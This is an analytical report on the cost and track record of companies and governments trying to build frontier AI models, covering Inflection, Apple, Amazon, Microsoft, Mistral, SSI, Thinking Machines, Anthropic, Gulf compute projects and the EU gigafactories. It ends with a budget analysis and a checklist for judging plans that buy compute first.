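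A start-up in this position needs either fast-growing revenue or an investor who will accept years of losses. The large technology companies could have funded those losses, but hiring the team was cheaper. Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million in its deal with Inflection, less than half of what the start-up had raised.

The three start-ups may not all have run out of options. Only Adept named fundraising as a reason. Inflection probably still had some of its money, and its leaders may have preferred Microsoft's compute and customers. In November 2025, Axios expected the tech giants to absorb more start-ups that lacked enough resources.

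### Apple: buying after falling behind

Apple has more cash than it would need for any of the programmes described so far, but it built its models mainly for its own devices. The models it presented in 2024 included a small one that runs on the phone and a larger one for its servers, which Apple trained on 8,192 of Google's TPU chips. In June 2025 Apple published comparisons by human raters in which its newer server model did worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier.

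Apple had also postponed a more capable version of its assistant, Siri. In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built its models, left for Meta. Its head of AI, John Giannandrea, announced his retirement that December.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as Apple's own cloud model. OpenAI's R&D compute alone cost about $5 billion in 2024, so building a comparable model would have cost Apple much more than licensing one.

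Access to a partner's model probably did not cause Apple's delay. Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT from December 2024, but Apple was still trying to build the new Siri on its own models then, and it turned to Gemini after that attempt had gone badly. The Gemini agreement does make another attempt harder to justify, because Apple earns its money from devices and can use another company's model for Siri if it is good enough.

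### Amazon: two years of Nova, then Ergo

Amazon had a closer partner in Anthropic. It had invested $8 billion in the company by the end of 2024, and it sells access to Claude through its cloud business, AWS. It could also afford a serious effort of its own. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $23.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

Amazon set up a division for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2023 under Rohit Prasad, who had long worked on its Alexa assistant, and the division released the first Nova models in December 2024. Prasad told Fortune (2024) that Amazon wanted to offer customers a choice of models from different vendors. A company with that strategy does not need to make the best model, and Amazon advertised Nova largely on price. When it released Nova 2 a year later, Amazon (2025) again put price for performance first.

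Amazon lost the leaders it had brought in or promoted. According to the Hungarian news report *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon* (PCWPlus), Prasad left at the end of 2025. Luan, who had come from Adept to run a new AGI Lab in San Francisco, left in February 2026. Amazon closed the lab in July, about a year and a half after opening it.

In the same month, Amazon stopped developing most of the Nova line, including its most capable models. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) described this as part of a retreat from a race that Amazon had never led. But Amazon was also moving its engineers and chips to a single new model. A Chinese report by 李, *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, presents limited compute as a reason for the change. Although Amazon owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses, its researchers compete for its chips with outside customers,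 including Anthropic.

Amazon released its new model, Ergo, with open weights on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, reports that Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token and that Amazon had assembled the team eleven months earlier. Eleven months is not a realistic schedule for a newcomer, because Amazon already had the chips, the data centres and three years of training experience.

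By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release. The gap varies a lot between tasks. The table gives the results, in per cent, that Amazon (2026) published with the model. Amazon ran most of the tests itself, including those of its competitors' models.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 75.2 |
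| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 12.9 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 72.6 |

Ergo scores one point below Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's very long tasks Fable 5.2 scores three and a half times as high as Ergo. Amazon kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data, but they come from its own businesses, so they may still suit Ergo better than an outsider's tasks would. Ergo's gap on them is therefore fairly strong evidence that it is not at the frontier.

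Access to Claude probably weakened Amazon's reason to build a leading model. Amazon's cloud business earns money when customers use Claude, and its stake in Anthropic gains value when Anthropic does well. But the reason did not disappear, since Amazon tried again after winding down its earlier attempt. Ergo is again aimed at customers who care about speed and price. On Amazon's private programming tasks, it averaged 14.3 minutes, compared with 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

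### Microsoft: a partner's model under contract

Microsoft relied most on a partner. After an initial $1 billion, it committed about $12 billion more to OpenAI, and in return it could use OpenAI's models in its own products. It continued to train large models for a while, including one with 530 billion parameters that it built with Nvidia in 2021. But it used GPT-4 and its successors in Bing and Copilot rather than its own models.

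Suleyman, who has led Microsoft's consumer AI since he left Inflection, said in 2025 that the contract with OpenAI had also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. A new agreement in October 2025 lifted the restriction and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models to 2032. Suleyman then set up a superintelligence team.

By then Microsoft had shown the new group's first large general model, MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100s. Microsoft did not publish the length of the run, but in three months at 40% utilisation that many chips can perform 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute in the worked example. The model entered LMArena's ranking in 13th place in August 2025. In February 2026 Suleyman said that Microsoft was aiming for self-sufficiency in AI, but in December none of the leading models was Microsoft's.

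Microsoft is the clearest of the three cases in which access to a partner's model weakened a company's reason to build its own. For six years it could get a frontier model without training one, and for part of that time its contract ruled out a full attempt. The partnership worked well as an investment, and Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth roughly $135 billion when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. But it gave Microsoft's own staff little experience with frontier training, which was the weakness Scott had described in 2019.

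### Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

None of the three best-known newer start-ups depends on a partner's model, but they do not all have the same goal.

#### Mistral

Arthur Mensch from DeepMind and two researchers from Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. It trained its December 2025 model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 H200s, which is 3% of the number of chips in the worked example.

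Mistral's main selling point is control, because customers can run its models on their own machines and European governments and companies can avoid depending on American suppliers. Mistral calls its models frontier models, but its current one, Mistral Large 4, scored below Ergo on 11 of the 12 tests in Amazon's full comparison, so it is probably more than six months behind the frontier. Mistral can stay in business that far behind as long as enough customers value control more than the last few months of progress.

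#### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that SSI was worth $32 billion in 2025, although it had no revenue, product or published research.

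Sutskever has argued that more data, parameters and compute will still bring progress but no longer the leaps of the past, and that today's models generalise much worse than people do. If a better learning method exists, a small lab could find it before the leaders. But the lab would still need a lot of compute to use it, and SSI plans to expand its own. When Nvidia took a stake in July 2026, SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). By August it had raised $7 billion (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). An investor said that SSI planned to release its first model that month, but as of late August it had not, so outsiders cannot tell how far behind or ahead it is.

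#### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines does not claim to compete for the top position. Its main product, Tinker, lets customers train models further on their own data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), which announced its first model trained from scratch, plainly states that Inkling is not the strongest model available. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, and the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens, which takes

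6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about $19 million at the prices used earlier. The release came in July 2026, some seventeen months after the company had introduced itself to the public and despite the loss of several founders.

The second generation improved quickly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes this to more efficient pretraining and a single large RL run. In November the model scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's main index, up from 13 for the previous small model. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, says this would make it the best open-weight model from outside China, but Ergo overtook it within a month. Inkling 2 Small is also far from the frontier, as Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index.

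Investors still seem willing to fund new attempts. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines was in talks in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. The figures come from what the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz told its own investors, and Thinking Machines had not announced a deal. Nvidia would supply about half the money, and a lab that trains models will spend much of it on chips.

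Newer companies can also raise large sums. Mirendil, a lab led by a former Google DeepMind researcher, raised $1 billion in November 2026, five months after raising its first $200 million (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). That might pay for one full programme built around a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but Mirendil, like Inflection, would then need new money for the next model.

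### Anthropic: the newcomer that succeeded

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 with a group of senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic early in 2021. They had worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws, so they had already trained the best models of the time. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large investment round, and SSI has since raised more than fifty times as much.

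Anthropic could start with so little because the frontier was much cheaper to reach then. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the compute in the worked example. Anthropic could learn to train such models on a small budget and grow as training runs grew. A company that starts in 2026 has to begin with runs hundreds of times as large or accept being behind for a long time.

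Even so, Anthropic took about three years to build a leading model. It released its first public Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI announced the stronger GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus passed the original GPT-4 a year later, within days of the release of Inflection-2.5.

At the time, both companies had experienced founders, a good model and rich technology companies among their investors. Inflection's model was somewhat weaker, but the more important difference may have been who paid to use it. Anthropic sold access to businesses and later to programmers. Its revenue was about $100 million in 2023, and Amodei has said it grew roughly tenfold in each of the next two years. By August 2026 its annualized revenue was above $65 billion, according to SemiAnalysis. Growth like this attracted investment from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia and paid for larger models, which brought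 in more customers.

Experienced founders alone do not explain Anthropic's success, because Inflection, SSI and Thinking Machines had them too. Anthropic also started early, found customers who paid more for better models, and may have been lucky. One successful company is not enough evidence to tell how much each factor mattered.

### All the attempts together

The table also includes Meta, xAI and the other developers from earlier sections. "Closest approach" is each developer's best result relative to the frontier, among results with a reasonable measurement.

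| Company | Money or compute | Closest approach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion raised | about a year behind, March 2024 | left the race in 2024 |
| Adept | about $415 million raised | not known | left the race in 2024 |
| Character.AI | about $190 million raised | not known | left the race in 2024 |
| Apple | ample cash | over a year behind, June 2025 | bases its models on Gemini |
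| Amazon | $23.9 billion operating income in one quarter | about 6 months behind, December 2026 | still trying |
| Microsoft | about 15,000 H100s for its first model | 13th on LMArena, August 2025 | still trying, also uses partners' models |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion raised in 2025 | probably over 6 months behind, December 2026 | sells models that customers control |
| SSI | $7 billion raised | no public model by late August 2026 | too early to judge |
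| Thinking Machines | about $2 billion raised, more in negotiation | 31 points against 65, late 2026 | sells customised models |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 GB300s for pretraining | last of six open models on DeepSWE, 2026 | still trying |
| Meta | about 1 million H100-equivalents | two points behind on one index, October 2026 | close, but has not yet kept up |
| xAI | about 0.6 million H100-equivalents | level, July 2025 | about 6 months behind at last measurement |
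| DeepSeek | about $6 million for the V3 run | about 4 months behind, January 2025 | no longer the best open developer |
| Moonshot AI | $17 million to $34 million for K3's pretraining | about 2 months behind, November 2026 | about 3 months behind |
| Anthropic | about 1.2 million H100-equivalents | level since 2024, with interruptions | shares the lead |

Adept, Character.AI, Apple and Thinking Machines mainly had goals other than building the best general model, and SSI has no public model to measure. Of the ten remaining companies, only Anthropic caught up with the leaders and kept up. xAI, Meta and Moonshot matched the leaders or came within a few points of them on at least one broad index, but did not stay there or have yet to show that they can. The other six remained further behind.

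Sorting these companies into groups involves judgement. Amazon and Microsoft made full attempts only recently, and someone could reasonably move Mistral to the group with other goals. OpenAI would count as a second success if the list went back to 2015, when OpenAI was founded and Google was the leader.

One in ten is also an unreliable estimate of a new attempt's chance of success. Even if the ten were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. They are not random, because a company gets onto a list like this by releasing a model or raising enough money to make the news. One that spent $200 million on chips, trained a poor model and quietly dropped it would not appear. Ten such failures would cut the rate from one in ten to one in twenty.

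Other distortions work in the opposite direction, making catching up look harder than it is. Several of the ten are still trying, and Anthropic would also have counted as a failure at the same age, because it had not released a public model two years after its founding. Companies that stopped early, such as Inflection, might have succeeded with more money. Some of the cases also involve the same people. Suleyman led both Inflection's effort and Microsoft's, and Luan's team moved from Adept to Amazon, so a weakness in one team's methods could be counted twice.

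## Judging a plan to buy compute first

Chips are the easiest part of frontier training to buy in bulk, so a company or government with a lot of money may order them first and look for people and methods later. Whether that makes sense depends on what the buyer wants the chips for.

### What compute secures

| Goal | Does owning compute secure it? | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Yes, with open weights or a licence | Microsoft used OpenAI's models in Bing and Copilot for years |
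| Renting capacity out | Yes, while demand lasts | SpaceX rents much of xAI's compute to Anthropic and Google |
| Bargaining for access or shares | Often | SpaceX offered Cursor compute and got an option to buy the company |
| Attracting researchers | It helps | Meta promised its recruits a lot of compute |
| Training soon after a team forms | Yes | Amazon released Ergo eleven months after assembling the team |
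| A working recipe | No | Meta had enough chips for Llama 4 Behemoth but never released it |
| A lasting team | No | About half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026 |
| RL tasks and graders | No | Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to build them |
| Paying users | No | Inflection's chatbot had six million monthly users but little income |
| A place at the frontier | No | Grok 4.6 was about six months behind when it came out |

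Running an existing model requires little besides chips and some engineers. One GB300 rack can hold a full copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so 200,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for about 1,100 copies. The owner would have a model about three months behind the frontier without training anything, but would depend on Moonshot for the next version.

The evidence that compute helps with recruiting is weaker. When Mark Zuckerberg was hiring for Meta's new lab in 2025, he promised "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. He also offered enormous pay packages, so it is hard to tell how much the compute mattered.

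### A budget of $10 billion for one year

Suppose a newcomer has $10 billion to spend in a year and first considers spending all of it on rented chips. How much computing time it gets depends mainly on the price. The $2.50 an hour in the worked example is close to what large customers pay on long contracts, but short-term prices are much higher. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, while the smaller provider Lambda listed H100s at $3.99. The table therefore also includes a price of $5.70.

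| | At $2.50 an hour | At $5.70 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents for one year | 457,000 | 200,000 |
| Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 6.4 days | 14.6 days |
| Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 | 26% | 12% |
| Share if OpenAI's capacity grew fourfold in 2026 | 7% | 3% |

Either cluster could finish the worked example's training run in one to two weeks. But $10 billion is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a fifth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year.

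The newcomer also has to pay people. At Anthropic's average cost of $1.3 million per employee, a staff of 500 would cost $650 million. If another $350 million goes on RL tasks, data and testing, $9 billion is left for compute. The next table compares that $9 billion with the cost of three programmes, assuming, as before, that total R&D compute costs 4.4 to 10 times as much as the final run.

| Final run | Final run alone, at $2.50 / $5.70 | All R&D compute at $2.50 | All R&D compute at $5.70 |
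|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | $0.18 billion / $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion to $4 billion |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Nesov's illustration for Fable 5) | $0.5 billion / $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion to $5.3 billion | $5.3 billion to $12 billion |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run) | $2.6 billion / $6 billion | $12 billion to $26 billion | $26 billion to $60 billion |

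The budget easily covers the smallest programme. It probably does not cover the largest, even at the lower price, and the newcomer may have to match that size by the time it is ready. Poor engineering would also use up the margin. If all the work ran at Beam's overall utilisation of 14% instead of 40%, the smallest programme would cost $5 billion to $11 billion at the higher price.

Serving users also takes a large share of compute spending, about 40% at Anthropic in 2025. If the newcomer spent the same share, it would have $5.4 billion left for R&D. That would be just enough for the middle programme at $2.50 an hour, but at $5.70 it would be enough only if the newcomer needed few experiments. Having no users would save the money spent on serving them, but it would leave the newcomer with no revenue to pay for the following year.

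Contracts to rent chips usually run four or five years, so a newcomer that rents $10 billion of chips a year owes $40 billion to $50 billion in total, whether or not its first model is good.

### How fast the chips lose value

If the newcomer buys instead, $10 billion would pay for about 260 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, or roughly 320,000 H100-equivalents. Running the site would cost about $240 million a year. Renting the same capacity at $2.50 an hour per H100-equivalent would cost $6.9 billion a year, so buying becomes cheaper after about 18 months of full use. The newcomer would first have to wait one to two years for the data centre.

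New chips reduce the value of old ones. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically offered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If the price of an old chip falls just enough to compete, it loses

1 − 1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23%

of its value in a year, 41% in two years and 73% in five. That is close to the 28% that Cottier and colleagues assumed for the first year.

Rental prices partly support this estimate. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median hourly price of three groups of chips from October 2024 to November 2026. The oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22% a year. Chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. These figures are rough because the set of listings changed from month to month, but they show that a shortage can hold up the value of older chips for at least two years.

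A buyer should not count on another shortage. If $6 billion worth of chips sat idle for a year while the company looked for researchers, the chips would lose about $1.4 billion in value at the normal rate of depreciation, enough to pay the staff of 500 for two years.

### Governments that buy compute

Governments often have other goals when they buy compute, such as national independence, models in the local language or income from data centres. A project can achieve these without coming near the frontier.

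#### The United Arab Emirates

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, began releasing its Falcon models in 2023. It wanted to make the UAE a producer of AI and gave away the weights. Its largest model, Falcon 180B, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that takes 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at the worked example's prices.

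Falcon 180B led a well-known ranking of open models when it came out in September 2023, but it was weaker than GPT-4, which was already six months old. The Falcon models of 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters. The programme achieved its aim of producing useful open models in the UAE, but it did not keep up with larger models from elsewhere.

In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 and several American partners announced a data-centre campus in the UAE of up to 5 gigawatts. The first gigawatt is mainly for OpenAI and would cost about $38 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The campus would make the UAE an important host for AI, but G42 would not learn how OpenAI trains its models just from hosting its computing.

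Access to chips also depends on the US government. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that the United States recently changed the UAE's export status so that G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence. This access ends in 2027 unless the company changes its structure. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which could help it keep the access. If the aim is national independence, such a sale would be a major sacrifice.

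#### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to carry out the country's AI plans. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the two targets would cost about $72 billion and $230 billion. Hancock puts the capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026 at 467 megawatts, about a quarter of the 2030 target.

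The money raised in public deals so far is much smaller. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) implies a value of about $5.3 billion for the whole company. A week later, Humain signed the loans described in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Even if Humain spent all of this money on data centres, it would pay for less than 90 megawatts. The sovereign wealth fund paid for most of Humain's early growth but now wants its companies to rely on it less. Humain is seeking another $2.5 billion from outside investors and hopes to list its shares by 2029, when it will still have most of its building costs to pay.

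Construction is under way on a larger scale than these sums suggest. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reports that Humain enlarged one data-centre project from 50 to 250 megawatts, to be built in phases. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October the company announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the total at about 27,000 chips, the first due in the last quarter of 2026.

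The remaining 34 megawatts would hold about 11,000 chips, or at least 27,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three and a half months. So Humain will soon have enough chips for a run as large as those behind most of the year's Claude models, if it uses them for training.

Humain's own products so far are more modest. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists the Arabic model Allam, the chatbot Humain Chat, a line of computers and a business product called Humain One. None is a frontier model, but Humain's published targets are for computing capacity. Renting most of a new site to an American customer is a success by that standard, though the company is still far from its target of 1.9 gigawatts. Humain also plans to attract more customers through a venture fund of $10 billion or more, which would invest only in companies that use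 Saudi data centres or employ people in the country.

#### The European Union's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for up to seven large computing sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. The aim is to train the next generation of AI in Europe, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) describes the plan as an attempt to catch up with the United States and China.

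The plan would cost about €30 billion. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU and its member states hope to provide more than €10 billion and expect private investors to add €20 billion. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened. The gigafactories would also use American chips.

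At $1.14 to the euro and $38 billion per gigawatt, the full €30 billion would pay for about 0.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is less than two-thirds of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it would be divided among seven sites. Each site would have roughly 155,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks. The committed €1 billion would pay for only about 36,000 H100-equivalents in total.

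There are no trained models to judge yet, since a new data centre takes at least a year to build. The compute could still be very useful to a team that already exists. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, and one gigafactory would offer about fifty times as much compute. But if the sites split their chips among many companies and universities, each may get too little for a frontier programme. Even then, the sites could make Europe less dependent on foreign data centres, though that is a different aim from catching up.

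### Three views of what matters most

#### Compute decides who competes

Epoch AI argues that compute matters more than efficient methods in deciding which companies can compete at the frontier. As evidence, it points out that neither Chinese labs' disadvantage in compute nor their lag seems to have changed much over time. It calls this a weak guess, because few companies publish their total compute.

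The argument is about labs with good methods and too few chips, so it doesn't imply that a buyer with many chips and poor methods will do well. Epoch AI itself thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and it notes that the five labs with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models.

#### A small, very skilled team comes first

In a memo to Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang recommended a small lab of very good people. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that he had become more convinced that small teams of very talented people were best for frontier research. Meta's return to near the frontier fits this view, as does the success of DeepSeek and Moonshot on far smaller budgets than those of the American leaders.

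But Meta was also building some of the world's largest data centres, so it never tested whether a small team could succeed without a lot of compute. Safe Superintelligence is closer to such a test, but it had no public model by late August 2026. Inflection had a small, experienced team and still gave up within weeks of releasing a good model.

#### Algorithms have driven most recent gains

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. The main evidence for this is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that Kaplan no longer considers training compute a sufficient guide to a model's capabilities.

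This is strong evidence that developers can build a better model without a bigger training run. It is weaker evidence about how a newcomer should spend its money, because Kaplan was discussing how to measure and limit AI progress, and because the compute used in a final run does not include the experiments that produced the better algorithms.

#### Where they agree

Compute can still matter under all three views. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Zuckerberg used it to recruit his team. It matters mainly because a lab needs it to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this into a forecasting model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows if compute grows more slowly. The paper assumes this link rather than measuring it.

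A lab with a lot of compute also benefits more from methods whose gains grow with scale. The Transformer, for example, reduces the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

The formula that Tadepalli uses, in which progress depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives an idea of how to balance the two. In the budget above, the newcomer spends $650 million on staff and $9 billion on compute. Suppose it moved another $650 million from compute to staff and could hire a second team as good as the first. Progress would change by a factor of

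2^0.55 × (8.35 ÷ 9)^0.45 ≈ 1.42,

so the lab would advance 42% faster with 7% less compute. The exponents are uncertain, and a second team of the same quality would be hard to find. Still, the result suggests that a plan with billions for chips and very little for people is badly balanced.

The three views differ more on what a lab should do when it cannot get everything it needs. Epoch AI's position would look weaker if Moonshot matched the leaders for several releases with a tenth of their compute. A leading model from Safe Superintelligence would support Wang and Zuckerberg's view. Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms would look weaker if Grok 5 reached the frontier mainly because it was very large, but outsiders could tell only if SpaceX published the model's training compute.

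#### When to order the chips

The best argument for buying compute first is that a data centre takes so long to open that researchers hired at the start may leave before it does.

This favours ordering early but keeping the first commitment small. The newcomer could reserve a site, rent a few thousand chips and hire the people who will lead the training run. The team can then test its methods at a smaller scale before the company pays for the full cluster. But chip prices may rise in the meantime, as they did in 2026.

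### Questions to ask about any plan

Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, told Air Street Press that the team exists to reduce uncertainty before a large run. An investor or official judging a plan can look for the kind of evidence such a team gathers.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What is the aim? | A written target, such as a maximum lag on two independent indexes, megawatts of capacity or rental income |
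| Does the target move with the frontier? | A forecast of the leaders' level on the planned release date, allowing for about 14 ECI points a year |
| Would an existing model be enough? | A test of the best open-weight model on the intended tasks, and a price for licensing a closed one |
| When will the chips be running? | Signed delivery dates, a power connection and progress at the site |
| Can the chips work on one model? | Chip types, distances between sites, and utilisation in a test run on thousands of chips |
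| Who will lead the run? | Names, their jobs in earlier large runs, and the dates when they can start and their stock vests |
| Does the recipe work? | Loss curves from models of several sizes, compared with an open model trained on the same compute |
| Are the RL tasks ready? | The number of tasks, the share that the current model sometimes solves, and checks for cheating |
| Is there enough compute for experiments? | A budget that separates experiments, the final run and serving users |
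| Who will pay to use the model? | Signed customers or revenue from an earlier product |
| Is there money for the next model? | Committed funds for at least two generations |
| Can another government cut off the chips? | The export licence, its expiry date and its conditions on ownership |
| What happens if the model is poor? | The right to cancel or sublet, and current rents for the same type of chip |
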